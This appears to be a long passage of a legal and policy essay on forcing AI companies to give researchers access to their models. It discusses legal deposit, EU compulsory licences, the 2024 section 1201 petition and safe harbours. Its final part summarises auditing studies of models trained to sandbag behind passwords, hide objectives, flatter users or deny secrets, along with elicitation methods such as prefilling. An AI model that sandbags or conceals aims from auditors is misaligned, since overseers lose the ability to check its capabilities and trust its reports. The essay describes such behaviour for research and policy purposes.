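Legal deposit avoids the problem of lawful access because the publisher has to supply the copy. Section 407 of the US copyright statute requires the owner of copyright or of the exclusive publication right to deposit two copies of the best edition within three months of publication, for the use of the Library of Congress. An owner who ignores a written demand for three months faces a fine of up to $250 for each work, plus the retail price of the copies. An owner who wilfully or repeatedly refuses faces an additional fine of $2,500.

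In *Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that the government's demand for physical copies of a publisher's books took private property without compensation, in breach of the Fifth Amendment. The government had argued that deposit was a voluntary exchange of copies for copyright. The court accepted that this had once been true. The first copyright statute, in 1790, required authors to deposit a copy to gain protection, and under the 1909 statute an author who ignored a demand lost the copyright.

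Congress later stopped making copyright depend on deposit. Since the 1976 statute took effect, authors have gained copyright as soon as they put a work into tangible form, and they keep it even if they never deposit anything. In 1988 Congress also stopped requiring a copyright notice, to comply with the Berne Convention, which does not let countries make copyright depend on formalities. When the Copyright Office wrote to Valancourt, the publisher would therefore have received nothing in return for its books. The judges contrasted this with a Supreme Court case in which a pesticide maker had to disclose trade secrets but got a licence to sell its products in exchange.

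The government disagreed with the ruling but did not take it to the Supreme Court. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) told Congress in a letter that the decision covered only the demand on this publisher. The judges had not decided whether the government may demand electronic copies, or whether requiring deposit would be constitutional if owners knew they could give up copyright instead at no charge. The Copyright Office planned to accept electronic deposits and to withdraw its demand if an owner abandoned the copyright.

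A law that required AI companies to deposit their weights would be closer to electronic deposit, since the company would keep its own copy. Hosted access would not transfer a copy at all. But the reasoning about exchange would still apply. Trade secret protection, like copyright, requires no application to the state, so a company that already had it would gain nothing by opening its model. Requiring access in return for that protection would therefore be as unconvincing as an exchange as deposit was in Valancourt's case.

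Legislators would do better to make research access a condition of something the company does not yet have and can decline, such as a licence to sell a high-risk model. They probably could not make it a condition of copyright, even if model weights turned out to be copyright works, because the Berne Convention does not allow copyright to depend on formalities.

### Compulsory licences

EU competition law can force a company to share what it owns. The EU treaties forbid a company that dominates a market to abuse that position. The courts have found that refusing to license intellectual property can be an abuse, but only in exceptional circumstances.

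In *Magill* (1995), the Court of Justice upheld a European Commission order that required three companies to supply their television listings to a rival publisher. The BBC, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ and the company that held the rights to ITV's listings each published a separate weekly guide. They used their copyright to stop an Irish publisher, Magill, from selling one guide to all the channels. Nobody else could provide the listings, and viewers wanted a combined guide that the three companies did not offer. By refusing without justification to supply the listings, the companies were keeping the market for weekly guides to themselves.

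In *IMS Health* (2004) the court turned this reasoning into a test. A data company wanted to use a rival's division of Germany into 1,860 zones for reporting sales of medicines. The court held that access must be indispensable to doing business in a particular market. Refusing access must also block a new product for which there is potential demand, lack an objective justification, and be likely to exclude all competition in that market. The court left it to the German judges to apply the test and did not itself compel a licence, although the case is sometimes remembered that way.

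*Microsoft* (2007) is closer to AI because it involved secrets. The Commission had ordered Microsoft to disclose technical specifications that rivals needed to make their server software work with Windows. Microsoft objected that the specifications were valuable and confidential. The EU's second-highest court assumed that they were protected by intellectual property rights or were trade secrets deserving equal treatment, and it upheld the order anyway. It also relaxed the new-product requirement, accepting that a refusal may be abusive if it limits technical development in a way that harms consumers.

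The order did not extend to Microsoft's source code, and Microsoft could charge a reasonable fee for the specifications. In 2008 the Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for charging too much, which the court later reduced to €860 million. The dispute suggests that a right of access can be of little use unless someone also controls the price.

Microsoft did win on one point. The Commission had wanted an independent trustee to monitor compliance at Microsoft's expense, with access to its staff, documents and source code. The court annulled that part of the decision because the Commission had no legal power to impose it. The trustee would have had much the same access that AI safety researchers now ask for, and a new statute could provide the legal power that the Commission lacked.

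Our university team would fail the competition test. It sells nothing, so a company that refuses it access does not exclude a competitor from any market. It would also be hard to show that one AI company is dominant while several sell comparable models. A commercial auditor might have a better case if a dominant AI company sold audits of its own model and shut out other auditors. The cases do establish that neither copyright nor secrecy is an absolute defence to compelled disclosure. The owners had to share because their refusal harmed competition and consumers, and the merits of the people asking mattered only to the extent that those people could reduce that harm.

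### Where the analogy breaks

Most research exceptions concern works that their owners have already released, but companies have never published the weights of their proprietary models. Courts are especially protective of an author's decision about first publication. In 1985 the US Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation*, a magazine that had printed excerpts from Gerald Ford's memoirs before the book came out. The D.C. Circuit relied on that case in *Green* when it said that copyright also serves a right not to speak.

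Advocates of access can reply that a commercial model is only partly private, because the public relies on its answers while the company hides how it produces them. The judges in the Sega case objected to something similar when they refused to let Sega keep unprotected ideas locked inside unreadable code. But Accolade had bought the cartridges, and the judges only refused to stop it from reading them. The reply also doesn't work for a model that a company uses only internally. Such a model could still be dangerous, for instance if it wrote the company's software or helped to train its successors, but that danger would then have to be the reason for opening it.

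Another objection is that hosted access would need the company's engineers, computers and security staff, whereas someone who copies an article does so at their own expense. Existing law weakens this objection because it already requires owners to do things for other people. British publishers deliver deposit copies at their own cost, and Microsoft had to write usable documentation.

In 2025 the Court of Justice went further in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for running apps on car displays. It ruled that a dominant company that has built a platform for outside apps may have to develop the software that lets another company's app work on it. The dominant company can take a reasonable time to do this and may be entitled to payment. It can refuse if the change would endanger the platform's security or is technically impossible.

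Legislators can reduce the burden further by letting the company choose the method. Szkalej notes that the Court of Justice accepted an order that let an internet provider choose how to comply, and suggests that governments could require publishers to offer researchers an API for mining. That proposal is about databases, but it resembles Bucknall and Trager's proposal for research APIs for AI models. The expense of hosted access is therefore mainly a question of who pays and how much, at least if the company can keep the system secure.

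The objection that a trade secret involves no bargain with the public is harder to answer. An inventor who wants a patent must explain the invention, and in return the state forbids everyone else to use it for a period. Copyright is a looser bargain, since it also protects unpublished works, but it too gives the owner an exclusive right that the state can limit for the public's benefit. The holder of a trade secret has no comparable right, because anyone who discovers the same information independently may use it. If a company that relies on secrecy has received less from the state, it is harder to argue that the company owes disclosure in return.

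Secrecy makes access more important, because a patent tells the public how an invention works and then expires, whereas a company can keep a secret for as long as it can guard it. That is a good reason to want access, but it does not explain why the company should have to provide it. The state protects companies by punishing the theft of secrets, but it also punishes the theft of bicycles, and that does not oblige cyclists to lend theirs to researchers, so the analogy with copyright fails on this point.

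### What the duty would rest on

Copyright supplies much of the design for an access law, but no reason to make an unwilling company open a secret system. Legislators could borrow the limits on the purpose of use and on competing uses, the duty to store material securely, and Article 6(4)'s sequence, which lets owners arrange access voluntarily before the state intervenes. Paying a company's costs would fit both the three-step test and the competition cases.

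Risk to other people is the most plausible reason to turn a permission into a duty. If nobody mines a collection of novels, the public loses some knowledge but is not in danger. A model that conceals its aims could harm people who never used it and never agreed to the company's terms. Governments already inspect aircraft and medicines because a failure would hurt other people, and this overrides the manufacturer's interest in privacy. They do so without first showing that the manufacturer received some special right.

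Copyright treats a trivial poem and a vital medical database alike, but a duty based on risk should concentrate on models that could do serious harm. Such a duty would also need better evidence than an exception does. Legislators can allow text mining without proving that any particular project will succeed, because the copyright owner loses so little. Before they make a company run a costly and sensitive service, they should have grounds to believe that researchers with deeper access would find dangers that they would miss by prompting.

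Risk alone does not justify giving university researchers access, since government inspectors could examine the models instead. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act follows that approach by reserving access for the Commission and the experts it appoints. Advocates of independent research need to show that outsiders would find problems that officials would not think to look for or would have reasons to overlook. Szkalej connects copyright's research exceptions with academic freedom, which includes the freedom to choose the question and method as well as the material. An inspector appointed to check a list of known risks lacks that freedom and may miss a new model's most worrying behaviour because it is not on the list.

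## The US rulemaking on AI research

In 2024 American officials considered a petition to let outsiders test AI models in ways that the companies forbid. It sought an exemption from section 1201, the copyright provision that bans breaking digital locks. The petition was probably the closest official test so far of whether a copyright research exception could serve AI safety. The officials agreed that the research was valuable and likely to be fair use, but they rejected the petition because they thought an exemption would not help the researchers.

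### How researchers win an exemption

When Congress banned breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works in 1998, a House committee worried that the ban would also prevent lawful uses of those works. Congress therefore set up a review every three years to consider exemptions. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, studies petitions and makes recommendations, and the Librarian of Congress decides. The first review, in 2000, produced two exemptions. In 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

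The Office sorts petitions into classes and takes written comments on each class in three rounds. Supporters file their evidence and legal arguments, opponents answer, and supporters reply. In 2024 the Office also held three days of hearings by video and met some participants separately afterwards. The Register must consult NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, and respond to its views.

Supporters must establish four things. The class must include at least some copyrighted works. The use must be likely to be lawful under copyright law, often as fair use, and it isn't enough that a court could plausibly find it lawful. The ban on breaking locks must be causing the researchers' difficulty, not market trends or other technologies. The difficulty must already exist or be likely to arise within three years.

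The Register judges that difficulty using factors listed in the statute. She considers how available the works are, both in general and for non-profit archives, preservation and education, and how the ban affects criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research. She weighs these against how lock-breaking affects the works' market or value. The Librarian may add other factors.

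Supporters of an exemption must show that it more likely than not meets the legal requirements. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register's recommendations, explains that the evidence must be concrete and that mere inconvenience does not count. The value of the research alone cannot justify an exemption, and an exemption does not release anyone from a contract or from other laws.

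### The petition

Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass locks on generative AI models to study their biases. His supporters soon asked for a broader exemption. They included the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers; HackerOne, which helps firms recruit outsiders to find flaws in their systems; and a group of academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford. They wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research, which they defined as good-faith testing for bias, discrimination, copyright infringement or harmful outputs. A study of whether a model conceals its aims would fit that definition only if deception counts as a harmful output.

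Supporters of the proposed exemption feared that the existing one for security research would not protect someone who showed, for example, that a chatbot discriminates by race. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum of their meeting with the Copyright Office, cites an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and professionals described a fear of legal reprisals.

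They also cited two more specific cases. In one, a team studying prompts that get round chatbots' safeguards had left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. In the other, the image service Midjourney had banned a researcher who reported that it readily produced copyrighted images.

Most of the opposition came from the entertainment industry. Trade bodies for film, music, video games and news opposed the petition, as did the organisations that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and an association of app developers. No AI developer opposed it in its own name. The disc licensors worried that an exemption for any device running AI might let people break the locks on films, because manufacturers had begun putting AI into televisions and disc players. The opponents also argued that the supporters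 had not identified a digital lock that they needed to break for their research. If the terms of service were the obstacle, the Office had no power to remove it.

### Why it failed

The Register first narrowed the petition to generative AI systems that companies run as online services, because the supporters' evidence of difficulty concerned only these. Researchers who had downloaded an open model did not report the same trouble. According to one of the supporters' sources, independent testing was concentrated on Meta's open models because researchers can run them locally without risking the closure of their accounts.

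She thought some programs in these services, such as the user interface, were probably protected by copyright. She left open whether the models themselves were, and doubted that a person typing prompts necessarily gains access to the model's code.

The Register sided with the researchers on fair use, finding that all four factors would favour them if their testing raised a copyright issue at all. Supporters had argued that the testing produces new information about a program instead of replacing it, deals with functional code, and copies little or nothing. They added that finding and fixing flaws would make the product more valuable.

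They lost on causation. The U.S. Copyright Office considered three kinds of supposed lock and concluded that the research probably did not involve breaking any of them:

- **Accounts.** A password system is a digital lock, and hacking through one could breach section 1201. But the researchers described logging in with valid accounts and then breaking the terms of service, or opening new accounts after a ban. Most federal trial courts that have considered the point hold that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
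- **Limits on the number of requests.** These only make a user slow down. OpenAI's own documentation explains how to space out requests to stay within its limits.
- **Safeguards against harmful output.** Countless ordinary prompts pass through these safeguards, so they do not control access to the system. The system appears to process a prompt written to get round them like any other prompt.

The Register concluded that the researchers' real difficulty was that someone else controlled the system. Even without section 1201, a company could ban an account, change a model mid-study without notice, or stop showing the scores behind each word, which grey-box research relies on.

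She found the two specific cases weak for the same reason. The team that tested Ernie had not said that fear of section 1201 limited its work, and the researcher banned by Midjourney had opened more accounts and finished the project. The record also included many studies of ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots that researchers had conducted without apparent trouble.

That last point is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers who are frightened off a study do not publish it. But the Register wanted concrete examples of research that somebody had abandoned because of section 1201, and the supporters offered none. She did not insist on lawsuits or threatening letters, and people who knew of abandoned projects could have described them, as researchers on films and books did in the same proceeding.

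The supporters had also drafted an exemption that did not suit their purposes. It covered lawfully acquired devices, and computer systems whose owner or operator had authorised the testing. The Register pointed out that researchers would qualify only if they had the company's authorisation, in which case they would not need an exemption.

In their memorandum, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers had asked the Office to say so explicitly if section 1201 did not apply to the barriers they faced. The exemption was refused, but the Register did say this, at least for the testing they described. Her view does not bind courts, and she made clear that she was not approving of researchers who evade bans. She also thought that an unnecessary exemption could do harm by implying that similar testing outside its terms was illegal.

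### What other officials wanted

NTIA's 2024 letter to the Register, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works*, supports an exemption. But NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts and request limits. It warned that if opening a new account after a suspension counted as circumventing an access control, ordinary disputes between websites and their users could become section 1201 cases, possibly criminal ones.

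NTIA and the Register disagreed about the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives its model before a user types anything. NTIA thought these instructions could be protected by copyright, and that if the company had trained the model not to reveal them, a researcher who got the model to do so would be bypassing a digital lock. The Register replied that such prompting, as the record described it, probably did not bypass one. NTIA's example is plausible but narrow, because an exemption based on it would help researchers read system prompts but would not help those who need activations or weights.

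NTIA also gave more weight to the researchers' fears. It argued that breaking a website's terms might carry a much lower penalty than breaching section 1201, so the statute could deter people even where the terms already forbade their research. This is a reasonable point, but it doesn't address the Register's objection that the company could still close the account if the deterrent were removed.

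The Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section also supported the researchers. It compared testing AI for harmful outputs to computer security research, and recommended that the Office consider how to exempt good-faith work on bias and other harmful outputs. Its support carries some weight because the department prosecutes computer crime and might have worried about misuse. Senator Mark Warner wrote in support of extending the security exemption to research on bias and other harmful outputs, provided that researchers showed clear signs of good faith.

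As a fallback, NTIA suggested interpreting the existing security exemption to cover some of this research. The Register declined, partly because nobody had formally asked her to expand that exemption. The exemption also requires a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorisation, so it would probably not have helped.

NTIA's preferred wording for the new exemption left that requirement out. The Register did not have to rule on this wording, but said she would have had significant reservations. Earlier exemptions were for people who had lawfully acquired a work or device, but this one would mostly apply to other companies' servers, which the researchers had no legal right to use. She would also have had to consider the risk of abuse, the cost of running the models, and the effect on companies' ability to offer free or cheap services. These objections also apply to compelled access.

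### The exemption for films and books

In the same document, the Register widened the exemptions for text and data mining. Since 2021, researchers at non-profit universities had been allowed to bypass the copy protection on films and e-books to build a corpus, a collection prepared for computer analysis. One researcher used a corpus to study how films released between 1980 and 2022 represented gender, race and guns. But researchers from other universities could use a corpus only to collaborate on the same project or to replicate its results.

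This wasted a lot of work. A laboratory at the University of Chicago had built large collections of American fiction, and outsiders constantly asked to use them for projects that its own members lacked the expertise to pursue, such as a study of how novels represent climate. Building another corpus was expensive, and breaking the digital locks accounted for little of the expense. A project at Bowdoin College spent $6,500 of a $100,000 grant on buying DVDs and breaking their locks.

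Groups representing authors, professors and libraries asked for permission to share corpora for independent research. Publishers and film companies objected that copies would spread. The Register supported access but not distribution, so a university may let outside researchers log in to a corpus on its own servers but may not send them a copy. She saw no meaningful extra risk of piracy if outsiders could not download the works. If universities sent each other copies, it was unclear who would be responsible for guarding them or how many further copies might be made.

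NTIA would also have allowed the copies. The lack of evidence of any security breach under the existing exemptions supports its view, but those exemptions had never clearly allowed copies to circulate.

The Register was more flexible about causation here. She found that section 1201 was not the main reason for the cost of building a second corpus, since most of the money went on preparing the material. But the wording of the existing exemptions also kept outside researchers from using existing corpora, and she could recommend changing it. The Chicago laboratory had received requests to use its collections and needed only permission to grant them. Changing the wording of an exemption could not have helped researchers if an AI company was unwilling to give them access.

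### A template for hosted access

These rules are fairly easy to adapt to AI because they already describe a form of hosted access, although the U.S. Copyright Office did not propose them for that purpose.

| Rule for films and books | Possible rule for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Researchers belong to accredited non-profit universities. | The same, perhaps with non-profit evaluators added. |
| The host university owns the copies or has a licence without a time limit. | The company hosts its own model, or supplies it to a trusted third party. |
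| Outsiders connect securely, with authenticated credentials. | Each researcher has a personal login to a research system. |
| The host prevents downloading. | Researchers take away results but not weights. |
| The host protects the works as it does its own highly confidential information, or by measures agreed with the owners. | The host uses the security that the company already uses for its weights. |
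| People may view the works only for text and data mining research or teaching. | People may use the access only for safety research, and not to build a rival model. |

The rules also relax the ownership requirement, which has caused researchers the most trouble. Outside researchers' universities do not need to own copies of the works in the corpus, because the host has acquired them lawfully and keeps control of them. An AI law could likewise treat the company's possession of the model as sufficient. Our university team would then need approval and a login, but would not have to show that it already had lawful access to the weights.

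The security standard should also be hard for an AI company to oppose, because the company could hardly complain that the protection it had chosen for its own secrets was too weak. It could still argue that giving outsiders access creates new risks, even with good security. The Register chose the standard in 2021, when she had little evidence about which measures would work and the two sides could not agree on any. The standard also avoids writing into law technical requirements that would soon be out of date.

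A ban on downloads would need more careful drafting for models than for films. Counting guns in a thousand films produces a table of numbers from which nobody could reconstruct a film. A researcher who records a model's activations, however, may want to take away a very large file, parts of which could reveal how the model works. Lawmakers would have to specify which measurements may leave the host's system and who checks them. If they allowed only summary statistics, other teams might be unable to verify the results, although those teams could apply to repeat the experiment on the host's system, much as outside researchers can now do with a corpus.

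Under the film and book rules, a copyright owner who reasonably believes that a corpus contains their work can ask the university hosting it about its security. Since 2024, a trade association can ask on its members' behalf. That change followed a dispute in which publishers and studios had sent letters to universities and received little information. NTIA called the timing, targeting and tone of the letters disturbing.

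With a proprietary model, by contrast, the company would often be both owner and host. It would not need to ask about its own security, but researchers would need a way to check that it was giving them the real model and had not limited their tools without telling them. The film and book rules do not cover this, because a university that invites outsiders to use its corpus has little reason to obstruct them.

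### Safe harbours

Some of the academics behind the petition were also seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and more than 20 colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which asked the companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects researchers who follow set rules, such as reporting flaws responsibly and respecting users' privacy.

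Longpre and colleagues saw that protection from lawsuits would not be enough, so they proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue researchers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would agree not to suspend their accounts for testing that its usage rules would otherwise forbid. To stop companies from protecting only researchers they liked, the paper suggested letting universities or other independent bodies choose who qualified, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

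The Register used this proposal against the petition. The proposal states that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions, which supported her view that changing section 1201 would not remove the main obstacle.

In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard version of such a promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive conflicting terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work.

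A promise of this kind can do more than the failed exemption would have. Section 1201 defines circumvention as bypassing a lock without the copyright owner's authority, so a company that authorises the testing removes the risk of circumvention liability for its own works without any rulemaking. The company can also waive its contract terms, which the Librarian cannot do.

But the promise covers only systems that the company controls. HackerOne noted in the 2024 proceeding that a model's developer might welcome testing while a business that had built the model into its own product did not. The companies with the most to hide are the least likely to sign, and one that has signed can stop offering the promise for future research.

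Even if every company signed up to a safe harbour, researchers would gain no new kind of access. In Hohfeld's terms, a safe harbour is a promise not to interfere with the access they already have. Researchers could test a chatbot harder and for longer without losing their accounts, which would help with questions that prompts can answer, but they still could not read the model's activations. A law that made safe harbours compulsory would have the same limit unless it also required companies to give researchers access to more of the system.

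### The 2027 cycle

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives the timetable for the next three-year review, which is under way. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office published a notice grouping the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026, opponents' comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The Office's summary names only the class on repair, so it doesn't show whether any of the ten covers AI research.

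If nobody petitioned for an AI research exemption in time, supporters may have to wait until the cycle after this one, because the U.S. Copyright Office may refuse late submissions unless the sender shows good cause. If an exemption has been proposed, its supporters will need the evidence that was missing in 2024, such as a named project that researchers dropped because they feared liability under section 1201, and a digital lock that they would have had to break.

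The text and data mining exemptions seem likely to be renewed. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, whose opponents raised enough objections to require a full review. Renewal would let universities go on hosting corpora for outside researchers until October 2030, when they would have to ask again. An AI company would have little reason to build a secure research system for a right that might lapse so soon, so a law on hosted access would need to last longer.

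## Experiments on what deeper access reveals

An access law that adopted the necessity condition from the Sega ruling would give access to a model's internals only to researchers who could not answer their questions by prompting it. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with access to weights, activations and gradients can run stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. In controlled comparisons since then, deeper access has helped less consistently than the paper's title suggests.

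### Access, data and computing power

Auditors can also be short of other things. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, count the number of queries an auditor may make and the computing power available to analyse the answers. They propose seven steps for working out what each resource is worth:

1. Choose an audit task, such as deciding whether a reply is a lie.
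2. Choose a score for how well the auditor does.
3. Design a probe, here a small neural network that turns whatever the auditor can see into a verdict.
4. Decide which resources to vary and which amounts to try.
5. Train and test the probe at every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat with other probe designs, keeping the best score for each combination.
7. Connect the combinations that reach the same score, as contour lines on a map connect points of equal height.

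Access and data are interchangeable if a single contour of equal score runs from plenty of access and little data to little access and plenty of data. The auditor can then trade some access for more data and score just as well. If extra data never improves the score, it cannot replace access.

Goyal and colleagues applied the method to three tasks.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
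| Question | How far apart are a model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the real response to a query, or the response to a different one? | Is a language model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, least to most | Prediction, raw score, hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers |
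| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Score | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

The classifiers were simple programs that sorted made-up cases into two classes. A model computes in stages called layers, and the auditors' access began at the output and moved inwards one layer at a time. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

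Internal access mattered little for fairness, reducing the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale where the gap between groups can range from 0 to 1. With reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can see without internal access.

For manipulation, by contrast, a probe that saw only predictions did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had. Averaged over all the other settings, adding the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries stopped helping after about 100, and a bigger probe rarely helped. A developer can easily report a "yes" in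 place of a "no", but activations near the input probably still carry traces of the query the model actually received.

This result is the most relevant to hosted access, because a researcher hosted by the company needs some way to check that the answers are genuine. But the simulated developer used a simple deception. It handed over real internals from the wrong query, whereas a determined company might forge the internals too. Goyal and colleagues think forging many layers would be harder than flipping an answer, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

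For lie detection, nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts did not usually make up for a missing layer. The probe averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer.

Mistral was an exception. The largest probe scored 0.849 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.856 with 1,000 transcripts and word probabilities but no hidden layers. Ten times as many transcripts therefore made up for the missing layer, so a company that wanted to keep such a model's internals closed could have offered more data instead. On Qwen, more data would have been a poor substitute, since 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.983 and 3,000 without it scored only 0.884. Legislators could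 not sensibly fix in law how many extra transcripts should replace a hidden layer, because no single number would suit both models.

The lie-detection results probably overstate the value of internal access. The text-only probe received compressed word counts for the question and reply, which are a poor substitute for the text itself. Every lie in its training set was also a false answer to a simple factual question, such as whether Bishkek is a city, so an auditor with an encyclopaedia would have caught these lies without access to the model's internals.

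The models were also following a hidden instruction to lie, and Goyal and colleagues accept that the probes may have learned to recognise traces of it. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lie, such as denying knowledge of an answer to someone with harmful intentions. Probes on Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one of these kinds.

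### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a secret in a model and another tries to find it. Advocates of deeper access often cite the game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the automated scoring that developers use to train chatbots. One supposed flaw was that recipes scored higher if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to conceal this. The model went on to exploit other flaws that the documents described but that it had not been trained to exploit.

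Four teams looked for the hidden objective without knowing how the model had been trained. The three teams with the weights and the training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model through an API, did not. The successful teams' methods included prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into patterns that a person can label.

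*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses this game as evidence for opening models' internals. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the winners also had the training data, including documents that described the flaws. The game shows that a lot of extra access is more useful than an API alone, but not how much the weights contributed. It also included no models without such flaws, so a team risked nothing by being too suspicious.

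A later game corrected that last problem, and the auditors lost. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that hide how capable they are. Such a model might deliberately fail a test of whether it could help with a cyberattack, and its developer might then release it with too few safeguards. A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were decoys that had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, but did not hide their abilities.

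The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes on the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeling all three innocent models as sandbaggers. Prompting failed largely because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to copy the answers of a genuinely weaker model. The probes did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the decoys' odd habits also triggered them.

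In a second phase, the auditors had 80 person-hours and could train the models further. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. This ambiguity matters less to a company that only wants to know what its model can do, because it can train the model this way without first deciding whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do so, though they warn that training may restore hidden abilities more easily in a model with a password than in one that hides them for reasons of its own.

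### When prompting works as well

Tools that examine a model's internals can appear useful only because nobody tried hard enough to get the same answer by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to rule this out. The researchers trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Some copies learned to explain the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and had to predict the rest.

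When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking for the explanation was the best method, with 81.8 per cent of predictions correct against 79.4 per cent for the best internal tool. When they gave no explanation, that tool reached 79.7 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent using the ten decisions alone. When they gave a false explanation, the figures were 78.7 and 75.0 per cent. The tools that helped were based on gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the decision. Other well-known tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not reliably improve predictions.

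The best tool's lead grew to about ten percentage points when the auditor saw only three decisions, and narrowed as the auditor saw more. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that data can sometimes substitute for access. For this kind of question, then, deeper access helps mostly when a model doesn't explain itself truthfully and the auditor has few examples.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into word predictions, both helped an AI auditor guess the secrets. But black-box techniques worked best in every setting. The most effective was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening of the model's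 reply, such as "My secret is", and lets the model continue.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, using one tool at a time, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

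With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. With the three best tools, all black-box techniques in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts, it succeeded in 51.6 to 58.0 per cent. Internal tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with internal tools than with chat alone.

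Results vary widely between individual cases. In one version of a model biased against AI regulation, ordinary chat found the bias in one attempt out of 16, and sparse autoencoders raised this to eight. An internal tool that describes activations in plain words found it in 14, and two black-box tools in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and no internal tool helped find this behaviour. A black-box tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation found it in 14 or 15 attempts out of 16, because the imaginary users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

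Several of the winning techniques require more than an ordinary chat account, although these results look bad for the argument that researchers need to see inside models. The researcher has to be able to write the start of the model's reply, make the model write the user's turn, or remove the chat format altogether. Companies can block all of these while still selling access to the model. Cywiński and colleagues count the techniques as black-box because the researcher sees only text, but a law that guaranteed only ordinary chat access would not make them possible. Allowing this control over format would burden a company much less than giving access to activations, and would expose nothing about the weights beyond what the replies reveal.

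### How far to trust the experiments

Almost all of these experiments used deliberately altered models, because researchers can only score an auditor if they know the right answer. A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, which would make tools that examine the model's internals look more effective than they are.

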